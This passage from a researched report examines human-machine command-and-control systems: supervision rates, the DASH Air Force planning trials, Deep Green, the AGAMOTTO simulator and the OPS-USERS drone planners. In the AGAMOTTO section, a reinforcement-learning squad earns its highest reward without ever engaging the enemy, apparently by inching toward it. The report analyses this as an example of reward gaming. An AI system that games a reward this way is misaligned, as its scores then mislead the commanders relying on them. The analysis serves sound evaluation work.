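With these numbers, the supervised machine does better than either the machine or the person alone only when about 17% to 37.5% of the machine's advice is wrong. Below that range, the supervisor overrides good advice more often than they correct bad advice. Above it, the person would do better alone. A brittle system can jump from the first row of the table to the last, skipping the middle rows where supervision helps.

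Persuading the supervisor to trust the machine more would not be enough in the last row. If they never overrode good advice but still corrected only half the errors, the error rate would be 30%. A supervisor who still overrode 10% of the good advice would have to correct more than 65% of the errors to do better than a person working alone. In real use these rates would also change, since a supervisor who noticed a run of bad advice would presumably become more suspicious.

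### What experiments on human–AI combinations find

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best baseline for how such combinations perform on average. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It puts the 370 resulting comparisons on a common scale by dividing each difference in performance by its standard deviation.

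| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone outperformed the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone outperformed people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. Explaining the AI's answer or displaying its confidence made no significant difference on average.

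This is partly encouraging for unanticipated situations, because combinations gained most when people were better than the AI, and people may well be better than a brittle machine when something new happens. The 34% example is therefore a warning about what can happen, not an estimate of the typical result. But the participants mostly faced a stream of similar cases, in which they could learn how good the AI was. A supervisor whose machine has worked well for months has learned to trust it under conditions that no longer hold when a surprise comes. Results also varied greatly around the average, and in nearly all the experiments a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so other divisions of labour remain largely untested. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists several features that can affect joint performance, including how much authority the AI has,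 when it has control and how finely the person can adjust that control.

Later evidence from medicine is mixed. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received sound advice on every case, while the others received advice containing deliberate errors on three. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, even though all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. This small study, a preprint, shows that the training did not protect the doctors from bad advice. It does not show whether they would have done better alone, because no group worked without AI.

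A combination of radiologists and software worked in a much larger trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored the scans and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In results published in 2025, AI-supported screening detected more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44%. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, against 1.76 in the ordinary-screening group. That difference could be due to chance, but it met the trial's criterion for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

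The trial had no group screened by software alone, so it could not establish whether the combination outperformed both radiologists alone and software alone. Screening is also nearly the opposite of an unanticipated situation, since the scans resemble millions of earlier ones and doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In the Swedish design, the software mainly directed radiologists' attention. That is a promising role for a machine in C2 as well, provided it does not classify unfamiliar cases as routine.

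### Supervision at machine speed

A supervisor may not have time to look at each proposal. One position in the military debate, associated with the US Army War College, is that human control becomes an illusion once machines act faster than people can follow.

A supervisor may not have time to check most of a system's actions. Suppose a system proposes 600 actions an hour and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one. The supervisor can check 120 an hour, or a fifth of them. If the rest go ahead unless vetoed, the organisation could still report that a person was supervising every action. But if the supervisor judges the checked actions as accurately as before, they correct only 10% of all errors and override 2% of the good advice. The error rate in new situations is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 55%, only slightly below the machine's 60%.

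Bainbridge described the same difficulty in 1983. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person cannot check them in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the human monitor had been given "an impossible task". Requiring a person to approve each action does not solve this, because the proposals would either wait until they were useless or be approved without being checked.

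Lacey argues for delegating execution to machines. Under this approach, a commander exercises control by deciding beforehand what the machine may do, where and for how long, and need not follow every action, just as a general need not follow every shot. The case is strongest where people could not act in time anyway, as with balancing an electrical grid or intercepting ballistic missiles. Delegation also spares supervisors a monitoring job that people do badly and frees them to think about the larger plan.

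Limits set in advance are themselves fixed rules. A commander who authorises a battery to fire at missiles for the next six hours has to decide before anything surprising has happened, when the least is known about it. Execution includes calculating an intercept, but in practice it also includes continuing to treat a track as a missile while its flight path changes, which can look like a detail but is a judgement. The Patriot crews' experience in 2003 suggests that the dangerous errors occur in such judgements. Delegation is easier to defend if the authority lapses once a person or a machine detects that the situation has moved outside stated bounds.

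Another objection is that a C2 system built for machine speed is fragile. It constantly needs working sensors, networks and data, and an enemy will attack all of them. If its staff have been cut to the number needed to watch it, nobody may be able to run the operation by hand when it fails. Fast connections between components also leave little time to stop an error in one from becoming an input to the next. Errors spread this way through the London ambulance system in 1992, though much more slowly.

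In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre imagines a "flash war" in which opposing machines escalate before anyone can intervene, and compares it to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In the crash, automated traders sold to one another in a falling market while other buyers withdrew. According to the American regulators' joint report of that year, the slide in the main futures contract stopped after an exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The pause worked at machine speed and did not require anyone to understand what had gone wrong.

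C2 designers could build in similar pauses, for example by limiting how many weapons a battery may fire before a person renews its authority. But an exchange can stop every trader at once, whereas a force that pauses alone gives its enemy time to act. How harmful the delay is depends on the task. An engagement against a salvo of missiles may last only a few seconds. Many other C2 decisions, such as choosing fixed targets or positioning ambulances for the evening, have to be made at machine speed only if someone designs the process that way.

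## Machines that generate and evaluate options for a commander

A commander who has minutes or hours to decide can have a machine simulate what might happen under each of several plans, and then choose one. Designers of this kind of hybrid want to combine the machine's speed in evaluating plans with the commander's judgement about whatever the evaluation leaves out. How well the hybrid copes with an unanticipated situation depends on what its simulator includes and on who or what generates the options.

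### From intent to decision

Suppose a brigade has to get supplies to an outpost that the enemy has surrounded. The commander first states the intent, to deliver the supplies before dawn, and the constraints, such as keeping heavy trucks off a bridge that a nearby town depends on. Staff officers or software then generate courses of action, in this case sending a convoy along either the valley road or a longer mountain road. A simulator runs each plan many times, varying unknowns such as where the enemy is waiting and how many trucks break down.

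The software ranks the plans by how often the supplies arrive and how many trucks are lost. The display should also show the commander which assumptions the ranking depends on and what is most likely to make each plan fail. The commander can then pick a plan, or revise one and run the simulation again.

These steps follow the way armies already plan. Park and colleagues, who propose an architecture for automating the process, divide it into mission analysis, development of options, analysis by wargaming or simulation, and decision. Preparation includes forecasting what the enemy will do, and they warn that a wrong forecast can lead to plans that fail. A simulator that bases the enemy's behaviour on the same forecast will not expose the error.

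### Precise answers from an incomplete simulator

Suppose the valley convoy gets through in 800 of 1,000 simulated runs, a success rate of 80%. The standard error measures how much that figure would typically vary if the software repeated all 1,000 runs with fresh random numbers:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013

That is about 1.3 percentage points, so a display might show the success rate as 77.5% to 82.5% with 95% confidence. This range covers only chance variation inside the simulator.

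Now suppose the simulator omits radio jamming. In reality there is a 30% chance that the enemy will jam the convoy's radios, and jamming cuts the chance of success to 20%. The true chance of success is:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The simulator's estimate is 18 points too high, which is the probability of jamming multiplied by the harm it does (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18). Running the simulator 100,000 times would shrink the standard error to about 0.13 points, but the estimate would still be about 80%.

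An error of this kind can change the ranking of the plans, because plans often differ in how much they depend on the missing factor. In this example, the mountain convoy does slightly worse in the simulator but needs less radio coordination.

| Plan | Success in the simulator | Success under jamming | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Mountain road | 75% | 60% | 70.5% |

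The mountain road is the better plan if the chance of jamming is above about 11%. A commander who has thought of jamming therefore only needs to judge whether its probability is above or below that figure, not estimate it precisely. Software could calculate such break-even points for each assumption and display them beside the ranking. Someone still has to think of jamming first, and an officer who asks what happens if the radios fail can contribute a lot without any data on how often they fail.

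Generating more options can make the problem worse. If software ran 300 plans 100 times each, and every plan was 70% likely to succeed, the top plan would typically score above 80% by luck. More runs would remove that effect, but they would not help with plans that score well because of errors in the simulator. A wide search is good at finding such plans, just as the trained opponent found positions that KataGo misjudged.

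In November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He suggested that AI might help by imitating individual commanders and operators. The Air Force also plans to explore the enemy's options with the same tools that it uses for its own. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently. This calls for caution, because a tool that plays both sides may overlook the same move on each.

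### Deep Green

Deep Green, a programme that DARPA was planning in 2007, left people to generate most of the options. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in an infantry brigade headquarters, where events often overturned a plan before anyone could carry it out. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, he defined surprise as a point in a battle at which the commander has no options. By that definition, an unpredicted event is not a surprise if one of the prepared options still works.

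Officers would sketch a plan on a screen and describe it aloud, and an interface called Commander's Associate would turn this into a course of action. They would do the same for enemy and neutral forces. Two other components, Blitzkrieg and Crystal Ball, would then work out the possible outcomes of combining these courses of action.

Surdu said that most combat models favoured the middle of the range of outcomes, whereas the simulator, Blitzkrieg, was supposed to produce futures that differed in kind. If two forces met, one might collapse quickly, one might withdraw and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might suffer heavy losses and pull back. Blitzkrieg would estimate how likely each outcome was and continue the simulation from there, building a branching graph of possible futures.

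Crystal Ball managed that graph. It selected which futures Blitzkrieg would generate before the operation and, once the operation began, used incoming reports to update how likely each future was. According to the DARPA solicitation quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, it would also score each future for value and flexibility, drop those that had become very improbable, and prompt the commander for new options where a likely future had too few. In the convoy example, reports of enemy troops near the valley road would raise the estimated likelihood of an ambush. Crystal Ball would then prompt the staff to plan for one while the trucks could still turn round.

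Asking people for options suited the intended users because, according to the solicitation, leaders in the field generally did not want courses of action from a machine. Presenting a machine's plan before the staff have formed their own view can also narrow how they assess a situation, and asking people for options avoided this. DARPA did intend to fund a few small efforts to generate options automatically, at first by having software vary the plans that people had drawn.

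#### Where the computing effort went

*A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation* (Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, 2008) describes one contractor's version, in which a plan is a chain of tasks, each with a stopping condition such as reaching a certain line or coming under fire. When a task ends or an event interrupts it, the software decides whether to split the simulation. The copies share the calculations up to the split, which saves time.

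Even so, the number of futures grows too quickly to simulate them all in detail. The contractor's design therefore matched the detail to the likelihood. For the near future, it would model individual soldiers and vehicles in futures with a probability above 50%, and whole units in those between 25% and 50%. Less likely futures would get a simple model, which Pratt and colleagues compare to the board game Risk, and those below some minimum probability would not be simulated. They call the 50% and 25% thresholds notional.

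This is a sensible way to use limited computing power, but the futures that would surprise a commander most get the least of it. Pratt and colleagues recognise that some unlikely futures need considering because their consequences are severe, and their design simulates a branch in more detail once it becomes more probable. But by then the commander may need the answer at once. The probabilities also come partly from the simulator, so if it underestimates a future's probability, that future will get a crude simulation that is unlikely to correct the mistake.

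A year later, two of the same engineers addressed some of these limits in *Use of Modeling and Simulation in Time-Critical Planning/Replanning* (Pratt and Franceschini, 2009). They expected that no single model would ever represent military operations accurately, and proposed running several that represent the same thing in different ways. If the models disagreed, the staff would know that a result depended on the choice of model. But if every model omitted jamming, they might all give the same 80% result.

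Their other proposal could detect events that no model had predicted. The software would compare each new report with its existing data. If the report contradicted the data or added to it, the software would rerun the parts of the graph that depended on that information and check whether the current plan was still viable. Each piece of data would carry a confidence level and an expiry date. Pratt and Franceschini thought the software could select a new plan automatically, but argued that a person should make that choice.

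DARPA set ambitious targets for the system, which was to analyse three options for each side within 30 minutes in the first phase and within three minutes by the end of the third. Surdu also named a better measure of success, which was whether warnings came early enough for a commander and staff to do better with the system than without it. He gave that interview before development began, and Pratt and colleagues were still choosing some of their models when they wrote, so both accounts show what Deep Green was meant to do, not how well it worked.

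### The Air Force's DASH trials

More recent trials have let machines generate the options. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Six companies and a team of military programmers took part in both the second and third trials.

DASH 2, in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Developers watched crews do this unaided, then built and tested tools to help them within two weeks. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than human-only teams and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an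 hour. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, says these tools also ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent.

DASH 3, in September, involved longer plans that combined several kinds of force. The problems ranged from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's.

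| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Build plans with several steps |
| Machine's time | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| People's time | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of machine's options | Similar to people's | 97% viable (best system) |
| Quality of people's options | No percentage published | 48% viable |

The figures for DASH 2 vary with what officials counted. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that ran the trials, told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that a machine had produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. The machine therefore produced about three times as many options. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that machines were about 400 times faster, which matches Claude's figures for time per option.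 All of these numbers support the claim that machines were much faster, but they are less informative about whether the plans would have worked.

### How good the machines' plans were

Claude said that the options from DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target. A reviewer would notice this error only by comparing the weapon with the weather, because the plan looks complete. Claude expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, and blamed the short development time for the lack of built-in checks.

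The number of options makes checking harder. With 6,000 solutions for 20 problems, a commander would have 300 plans to check for each problem. If 70% were valid, 90 invalid plans would be mixed in with the valid ones. Checking all 300 at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, so in practice the commander would depend on the machine's ranking.

Errors can also share a cause. The Department of War reported that, in one case in DASH 2, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Most of that tool's invalid recommendations therefore came from one fault. A reviewer who finds a bad plan should suspect the tool's other plans, and a commander who wants real alternatives may need some from a different tool or from people.

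*Breaking Defense* contrasted DASH 3's result with earlier Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. The organisers of DASH 3 watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, and reported none. But their simulation did not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. Henley's examples of these effects are closed airfields and delays, not clouds that block a sensor. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about the kind of error Claude described from DASH 2.

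#### What the comparison with people leaves open

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, explained many of their limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The Air Force sponsored the tools and also evaluated the plans. Neither Henley nor *Breaking Defense* reports who the judges were, what standard they applied, how many plans they rated or whether they knew which came from machines. A judge's opinion that a plan is viable is also a weaker test than success against an opponent who fights back.

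Most members of the human teams had trained in Air Force operations, but the problems also involved electronic warfare, ships, space and cyber operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare equipment. Participants normally use classified networks with real performance data, but the trial used unclassified approximations. The organisers also deliberately put them under time pressure. The 48% reflects these conditions, and a full headquarters with specialists in each field might have done much better.

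People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and tables. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools retained everything. That is an advantage for machines in a complex operation. But the developers of the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that their software could use it. The machine's time of under a minute excludes this work. In a sudden crisis, someone would have to prepare the new data in the same way, or the software would have to use unprepared data.

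The 97% is also the score of the best system, which the Air Force could identify only after seeing the results, and picking a winner that way inflates its score. If seven tools were all really 85% reliable and judges rated 30 plans from each, the best would score about 93% on average. An effect of this size could not explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score lower on new problems. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' viability scores, which would show what a buyer could expect from a typical tool.

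The percentage of viable options is also an odd measure of success, because a commander carries out only one plan. Suppose each option's viability is independent of the others. A human team that offers three options, each with a 48% chance of being viable, has an 86% chance of including at least one viable option. A machine that offers ten options at 97% has a 26% chance of including at least one bad one. In both cases, success depends on whether the commander can tell the viable options from the bad ones, which the published results do not cover.

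The problems were new to many of the people but not unanticipated, because the organisers had written the scenario and the briefing supplied the weapons' performance and the commander's aims. DASH 3 therefore tested how well each side could absorb a large amount of unfamiliar information, and the best machine did this very well. To test brittleness, the organisers would have to introduce a change partway through that the briefing had not covered, as Chadwick and colleagues proposed for simulated battles.

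The results also don't establish whether people and machines together do better than machines alone. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people alone with people using machines, and the published results of DASH 3 compare the best machine's options with people's. Neither included a published comparison of a combined team with the machine alone, so adding people could have improved the machine's results, worsened them or made no difference. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If people reliably turned those into complete plans, the combined team may have beaten the machine, but nobody has published a score for the combined team in DASH 3.

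Ohlund concluded that none of the tools was ready for operational use. His team counts 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out, and generating courses of action is only one of them.

#### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several of these steps in a two-week trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Separate tools identified and categorised possible targets, matched them with suitable forces and generated courses of action. Ohlund said the early results resembled the previous ones and showed much faster decisions, but that analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). One participant, Captain Adam Sochia, said his team completed five or six tasks an hour with the tools, compared with one without them (*美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍*, published by the Taiwanese outlet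 商傳媒, 2026).

Linking tools lets errors build up from one step to the next, as in the agentic systems described earlier. A wrong label in the first step could make a flawed plan in the last step look sound. MASH offered a chance to measure this, but the early results concern speed and the number of options.

A later DASH event put a member of the Space Force in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on the operators' workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's attention, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. This is valuable if operators use that attention to look for what the software has missed. The article gives no viability figures, so the 97% from DASH 3 remains the main published evidence on the quality of these tools'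 plans.

### AGAMOTTO

In DASH, the machines had carefully prepared data and help from their developers. A squad or platoon leader has neither, and may have only a few hours to plan. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute for such leaders. The prototype connects a combat simulator to the map-based planning software that many American units already carry.

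The leader draws a route and marks where the enemy is expected. AGAMOTTO sends these to the simulator in a standard military message format, and the simulator builds a matching scene from a digital copy of the terrain. In simulation mode, the simulator plays out the leader's plan. In generation mode, it uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and simulated soldiers repeatedly try different actions to find a better plan. The results are supposed to return to the leader's map.

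Corbett tested both modes in a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California, with about ten soldiers on each side and only small arms. He used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and set a limit of six hours. Simulation mode worked at this scale, in that the simulated squad appeared in the right place and followed the route. A leader could use this mode to estimate how long a move would take and at what range a fight might start.

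Generation mode did not work. The squad's task was to destroy the enemy squad, and the software learned from this scale of rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed | −5 |
| One enemy killed | +0.45 |
| One of its own soldiers killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings it closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
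| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

After almost four hours of training, the squad's average reward had levelled off at 7.75, but the squad had not killed anyone. Corbett then changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training | Average reward | Enemy kills per attempt | Own losses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 |
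| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards for individual kills or losses | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The version with the highest reward never harmed the enemy. The only version that did had the second-lowest reward, though it also had fewer ways to earn points. Without kills, the squad could earn points only by moving closer to the enemy, so it presumably built its score by approaching without winning a fight. Moving away lost less than half the points that moving closer earned, so even going back and forth would have raised the score. Corbett attributes the result to the software settling too early on a path that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. A commander who saw only the scores would have ranked the one plan that harmed the enemy second to last.

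This small experiment illustrates why a commander should see what happens in a simulated plan as well as its score, since a replay would have shown at once that nobody had attacked. It covered one task, one village and five versions of one learning method, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning cannot work here.

The simulator also has gaps. Its soldiers cannot enter buildings or take cover in them, which matters in a village, and they cannot call in artillery, use drones or send scouts ahead. Corbett did not simulate weather. He also points out that the Army's C2 systems have no effective way to display uncertainty, so a leader might see one predicted outcome when the simulator had produced a wide range of them.

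Corbett's next step is to start the search from the leader's own plan instead of from random movements. One method would train the software to imitate the plan. Another, called advantage-weighted actor-critic, would also use the rewards. It estimates each action's advantage *A*, which is how much better the action is than what the software would normally achieve from the same position, and weights the action by e<sup>*A*/λ</sup>. With λ set to 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1. The software would therefore copy the strong parts of the leader's plan and try to replace the weak ones.

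Corbett had not yet tested either method. Starting from a human plan should save time, because the software would no longer have to find a way to reach the enemy by chance. It might also keep the search close to the leader's first idea, even when the situation required a different one. The software would still score every change by the same rewards, so a leader whose goal had changed from destroying the enemy to getting the squad out would first have to change the rewards. Corbett plans a study with real leaders, which would have to show whether they make better plans with the tool in the time they have.

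## Planners that people steer during a mission

Some hybrid systems keep a planner running throughout the mission and let one person steer it by adding tasks, changing priorities or rejecting part of a plan. In contrast, a commander who picks from a list of finished plans has to go back to the list when something changes. Most of the experiments with steerable planners put one operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles, where events happen too quickly for anyone to plan every route by hand.

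*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of an unmanned aerial vehicle as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the vehicle stable, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission. An operator who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for the mission. In one study the paper reviews, software handled the two inner loops, and one person could manage up to 12 cruise missiles. In another, of unmanned combat aircraft attacking air defences, the limit was about five aircraft.

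### Who does what in OPS-USERS

OPS-USERS is a test system in which one operator and an automated planner search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a version with an unmanned helicopter, fixed-wing aircraft, boat and armed aircraft. The operator handles the work that needs judgement, and the planner does the rapid calculation.

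| Job | Operator | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Marks areas to search and their priority | Plans each vehicle's path |
| Identification | Labels each target hostile, friendly or unknown | Alerts the operator to a new target |
| Tracking | Sets each target's priority | Schedules return visits |
| Weapons | Confirms that the target is hostile and approves the launch | Keeps the armed aircraft in position |
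| Refuelling | None | Sends vehicles back to base in time |
| Overall plan | Approves the list of tasks or asks for changes | Decides which vehicle does which task, and when |

When the planner finds a plan it scores at least 10% higher than the current one, a button on the operator's map lights up. Pressing it opens a screen that compares the current plan, the proposed one and a working copy. The operator can drag an unassigned task into the working copy, and the planner tries to fit it in. If no vehicle has the time or fuel, the task is removed from the working copy. The vehicles adopt a new list of tasks only after the operator approves it, but they can swap tasks among themselves and carry on if they lose contact.

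The planner searches by keeping a map of cells, each with a probability *p* that it contains an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of a cell without finding anything new, the planner updates the probability:

*p*<sub>new</sub> = *p*(1 − *f*)

If a cell has a 10% chance of containing a target and the vehicle observes 80% of it, that chance falls to 2%. It then rises over time because targets may move in from neighbouring cells. Vehicles with time to spare follow the path most likely to reveal a target, but they plan only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. With eight directions at each waypoint, there would be 4,096 paths of four waypoints and almost 17 million of eight. The planner can therefore keep searching nearby while a promising area farther away goes unsearched. An operator can correct this by marking that area as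 a search task.

### How the vehicles divide the tasks

The vehicles share out the approved tasks using the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). It works like an auction without an auctioneer. In the bidding phase, each vehicle builds a list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that would most improve its own plan. Its bid for a task is the size of that improvement. In the conflict-resolution phase, the vehicles exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task also drops any tasks it added afterwards, because it calculated those bids assuming it would also do the lost task. The two phases alternate until nothing changes.

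Suppose vehicles A and B have three tasks to divide and can each take at most two. A task is worth 20 points, minus one for every minute before a vehicle arrives. The table gives the travel times in minutes.

| From | To task 1 | To task 2 | To task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Vehicle B | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Task 1 | – | 5 | 9 |
| Task 2 | 5 | – | 4 |

Vehicle A does best by starting with task 1, which it can reach in 4 minutes, so it bids 16 for that task. It could then reach task 2 at minute 9, so it bids 11 for that task. Vehicle B also plans to start with task 1 and bids 14 for it. It bids 9 for task 2, which it would reach at minute 11.

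| Round | A's bids | B's bids | Result of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task 1: 16, task 2: 11 | Task 1: 14, task 2: 9 | A holds tasks 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Unchanged | Task 2: 13, task 3: 9 | A holds task 1, B holds tasks 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Could offer only 7 for task 3 | Unchanged | No change, so the auction ends |

Vehicle B lost task 1, so it can go straight to task 2 and arrive at minute 7. Its bid rises from 9 to 13, which beats A's 11. The final plan scores 16 + 13 + 9 = 38, the highest total possible here, although choosing tasks one at a time does not always produce the best plan.

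Each vehicle needs only the others' bids, not their positions or routes. In the experiment described next, the software could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. The operator can change which tasks are in the auction and how much each is worth, but cannot give an order to a particular vehicle.

### What nine cooperative operators added

Cummings and colleagues trained people for about half an hour, then gave each three ten-minute missions. The software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. Nine operators worked with the planner as instructed, though they changed about 30% of its plans. The researchers compared their missions with 27 trials in which a single operator opened every proposed plan on time and accepted it.

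| Measure | Nine collaborating operators, compared with always accepting |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference with prompts every 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More at every interval, by over 20% and up to 50% |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No significant difference |

People seem to have improved the quality of the search as well as its extent. When prompted every 120 seconds, they covered about as much ground as the planner would have covered without them, but found more targets. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to people recognising where to look and when to go back. There was less room to improve tracking, because the planner already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time. Once someone had labelled a target hostile, neutralising it followed fixed steps, and a person approved the launch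 in both conditions.

The obedient operator differed from the nine by never changing a plan and never adding a search task. The comparison therefore cannot separate the value of correcting the planner's schedule from the value of suggesting where to search. It also does not show how the planner would have performed without having to wait for a human. The planner could typically produce an improved plan every ten seconds, but the experimenters held plans back to keep the prompts regular, and new tasks waited for approval. The planner's own search improved as the interval between prompts grew, probably because vehicles waiting for new tasks had more time to search. A better-chosen interval might have narrowed the gap without any human judgement.

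#### The selection problem

The nine collaborators were among 31 participants, all of whom the researchers had asked to consider new plans when prompted. A statistical analysis showed that only these nine had done so consistently. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and the researchers left them out of the comparison because the nine had performed significantly better. The result therefore shows what some operators can add rather than the average operator's contribution.

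The difference could be large. Suppose the nine found 40% more targets than the obedient operator, while the other 22 found 10% fewer. The average gain across all 31 would be only about 4.5%. The paper does not compare the other 22 with the obedient operator, but a fuller analysis of the same participants, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), gives reason to think that some of them did harm. It found that operators who ignored the planner's prompts and forced rapid replanning raised their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

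The nine good collaborators played more video games than average, and none had military experience. An armed force would therefore need to find out whether it could select such people from its own ranks or train them. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes to unmanned vehicles, although Clare and colleagues mention an OPS-USERS experiment in which military experience made no difference to performance or workload.

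The experiment is also a limited test of unanticipated situations. The targets were hidden and kept moving, but the planner modelled that kind of uncertainty. The targets followed set paths and did not try to evade the vehicles, and no vehicle could be destroyed. The gain came mostly from compensating for the planner's short lookahead, a weakness its designers knew about.

### Letting operators change the objective

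The OPS-USERS planner originally scored plans with a fixed objective function. A commander's priorities may change during a mission, so Clare and colleagues tested whether operators would do better if they could change the function. Operators could switch five quantities on or off: area covered, search tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed, and fuel saved. Switching a quantity on gave it a weight of 1, and switching it off reduced the weight to 0.05, or to zero for destroying targets.

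Thirty people, mostly students, took part in three groups of ten. One group had the fixed function, another could switch on one quantity at a time, and the third could switch on any combination. Each person did two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, from covering ground without attacking anything, to searching particular areas, to keeping close track of targets, and finally to destroying all hostile targets.

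The three groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. This does not prove the interfaces were equally good, because a simple comparison between two groups of ten will more often than not miss a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations.

Some narrower measures did differ:

- **Situation awareness.** Operators who could combine quantities were better than those with the fixed function at relabelling unknown targets after new intelligence arrived. They also answered more questions about the mission correctly, but that difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).
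- **Workload.** The groups were busy for similar shares of the time and felt equally busy. At some points in the changing mission, people who could adjust the function answered messages faster, which suggests they had attention to spare.
- **Following orders.** Operators limited to one quantity found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the top priority. But three of the ten also destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the interface made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all three being in that group.

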